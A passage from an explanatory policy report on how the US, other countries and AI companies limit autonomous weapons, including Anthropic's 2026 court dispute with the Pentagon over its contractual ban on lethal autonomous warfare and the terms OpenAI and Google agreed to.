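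The draft would also add to the directive a requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would have to record its target data and the logic it used to select targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would fill some of the gaps that make mistaken strikes hard to investigate. A strict reading of the supervision requirement could rule out a drone that searches for targets with no radio link. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what level is appropriate, so a future administration might argue that choosing the area and time limit was enough.

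The draft is much firmer on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one, though it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against a realistic enemy. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, making the new testing rules harder to carry out.

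NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Both houses would still have to pass it, and they could change or remove any of these provisions. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

#### The new command

On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to reach its first working stage.

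A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 would apply to it as it does to the rest of the department, but a headquarters judged by how fast it delivers drones would have a strong incentive to ask for waivers.

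### How other countries' rules compare

**Ukraine.** Officials say that a person makes the final decision to strike, and news reports sometimes describe this as a ban on leaving that decision to AI. No text of the ban appears to be public, so it is unclear whether it is a law, an order or a custom, or what happens to a unit that breaks it. The Azov corps seems to follow the rule, since a person makes its attack decisions even though its software could. The former defence minister has described tests in Crimea in which AI selected targets independently, so the rule may have exceptions or may never have covered such tests.

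**Britain.** A 2022 policy paper calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As in the United States, that can mean setting limits in advance, so the policy does not always require a person to approve the strike. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, has set binding procedures for the ministry's staff on testing and responsibility since 2024. Both documents are public and Parliament can question ministers about them, but the ministry mostly checks its own compliance and does not publish its legal reviews of weapons.

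Russia, China and Israel do not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Russia has told UN meetings that in 2022 its defence ministry approved a concept for AI in weapons, and it argues that each state should decide what form human control takes. China called for weapons to stay under human control in a 2021 position paper, but the paper is a diplomatic document and doesn't bind Chinese commanders. The Israeli military says its analysts must verify targets independently, but its account of Lavender concerns lists of proposed targets and doesn't establish what a drone may attack after launch.

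| Country | Main rule or statement | Binding inside the armed forces? | Public? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Text yes, individual reviews no | Pentagon leaders, with oversight by Congress |
| Ukraine | Officials' statements that a person decides | Unclear | No text found | Presumably commanders |
| Britain | 2022 policy and JSP 936 | JSP 936 is | Yes | The ministry, with questions from Parliament |
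| Russia | 2022 defence ministry concept | Probably | Described in UN papers | The ministry |
| China | Papers for UN talks | No | Yes | Nobody outside the government |
| Israel | Statements about checking targets | The military says so | Only in outline | The military's own lawyers and investigators |

In every country in the table, the organisation that wants the weapon also does most of the enforcement. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare its conduct with them. A court might punish an unlawful attack under the law of armed conflict, but it would be unlikely to stop a lawful one just because officials had skipped an internal review.

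The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require human control of them. Constantin points out that a European company that objected to a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt by a company to set such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans.

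In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons therefore rested partly on the limits of current technology and could weaken as models improved, while his objection to surveillance would grow stronger.

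The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But it argued that a company cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because voters cannot remove its chief executive as they can a president.

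That argument is strongest for limits imposed in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. But a military that builds its planning around one model can't replace it quickly, so even a limit agreed in advance may constrain commanders in ways they did not expect.

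#### The government's response

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a status that can exclude a company from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

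Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the label partly on the grounds that Anthropic can alter its models. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

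The government applied the label under two laws, so two courts heard the case and reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company had no back door into the models the Pentagon was using, could not see how the department used them, and had set limits that were "purely contractual". She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

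On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The law behind it defines risk more broadly, and the majority decided that it covers any manipulation that could stop a product from working, whatever the motive. The majority did not consider the absence of a back door decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on models that are never updated. The decision lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

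The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for covert sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk being labelled a security threat too.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. But the dispute has already had much of its practical effect. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers.

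Neither court decided whether an autonomous weapon needs a human in control. Anthropic's term would have barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, even in a weapon that had passed both senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. Without that term, the government decides whether Claude or a competitor's model is reliable enough for that use.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. The agreement allows all lawful uses but, according to the company, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than a ban because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not human control of each strike. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so relaxing the directive later would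 not weaken the contract's terms.

OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software around them. This technical restriction may be the main practical safeguard. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, so the restriction would keep the models out of the weapons most likely to act alone. The models could still help to plan those weapons' missions before launch.

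Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

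| Company | Autonomous weapons | What the company can do about a lawful use it dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited | Refuse the contract, which led to its removal |
| OpenAI | Barred where existing rules require human control | Rely on its cloud controls and the contract |
| Google | Reportedly discouraged without appropriate oversight | Reportedly no veto |

Some staff at these companies disagree with their employers. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

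### What company limits cannot reach

All three sets of terms concern large general-purpose models, which armed forces have so far used more for analysis and planning than for steering weapons. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. People approved those attacks, so a ban on autonomous warfare would not have applied. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data was out of date. There is no public finding that Claude caused the error, but a rule about autonomous weapons would not cover this kind of mistake.

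A company also loses most of its influence over how a model is used once it publishes the model for anyone to download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta's licence prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to take the copies back. An American supplier's refusal would likewise have less effect if the Pentagon could adapt an open model instead, as NSPM-11 encourages. OpenAI has published open models, and the bids it joined in the drone orchestrator contest included some of its open-source technology.

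Small vision software is even harder to control. A detector that finds trucks in a video can run on a cheap computer inside a drone, without a chatbot, a cloud service or a contract with a leading AI company. A developer can train it with free software and a few thousand labelled pictures. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used YOLO detector, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Other people had already copied his code and kept improving it.

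Hardware sellers have a little more leverage because someone has to ship each chip, but ordinary Nvidia computers still ended up in Russian drones.
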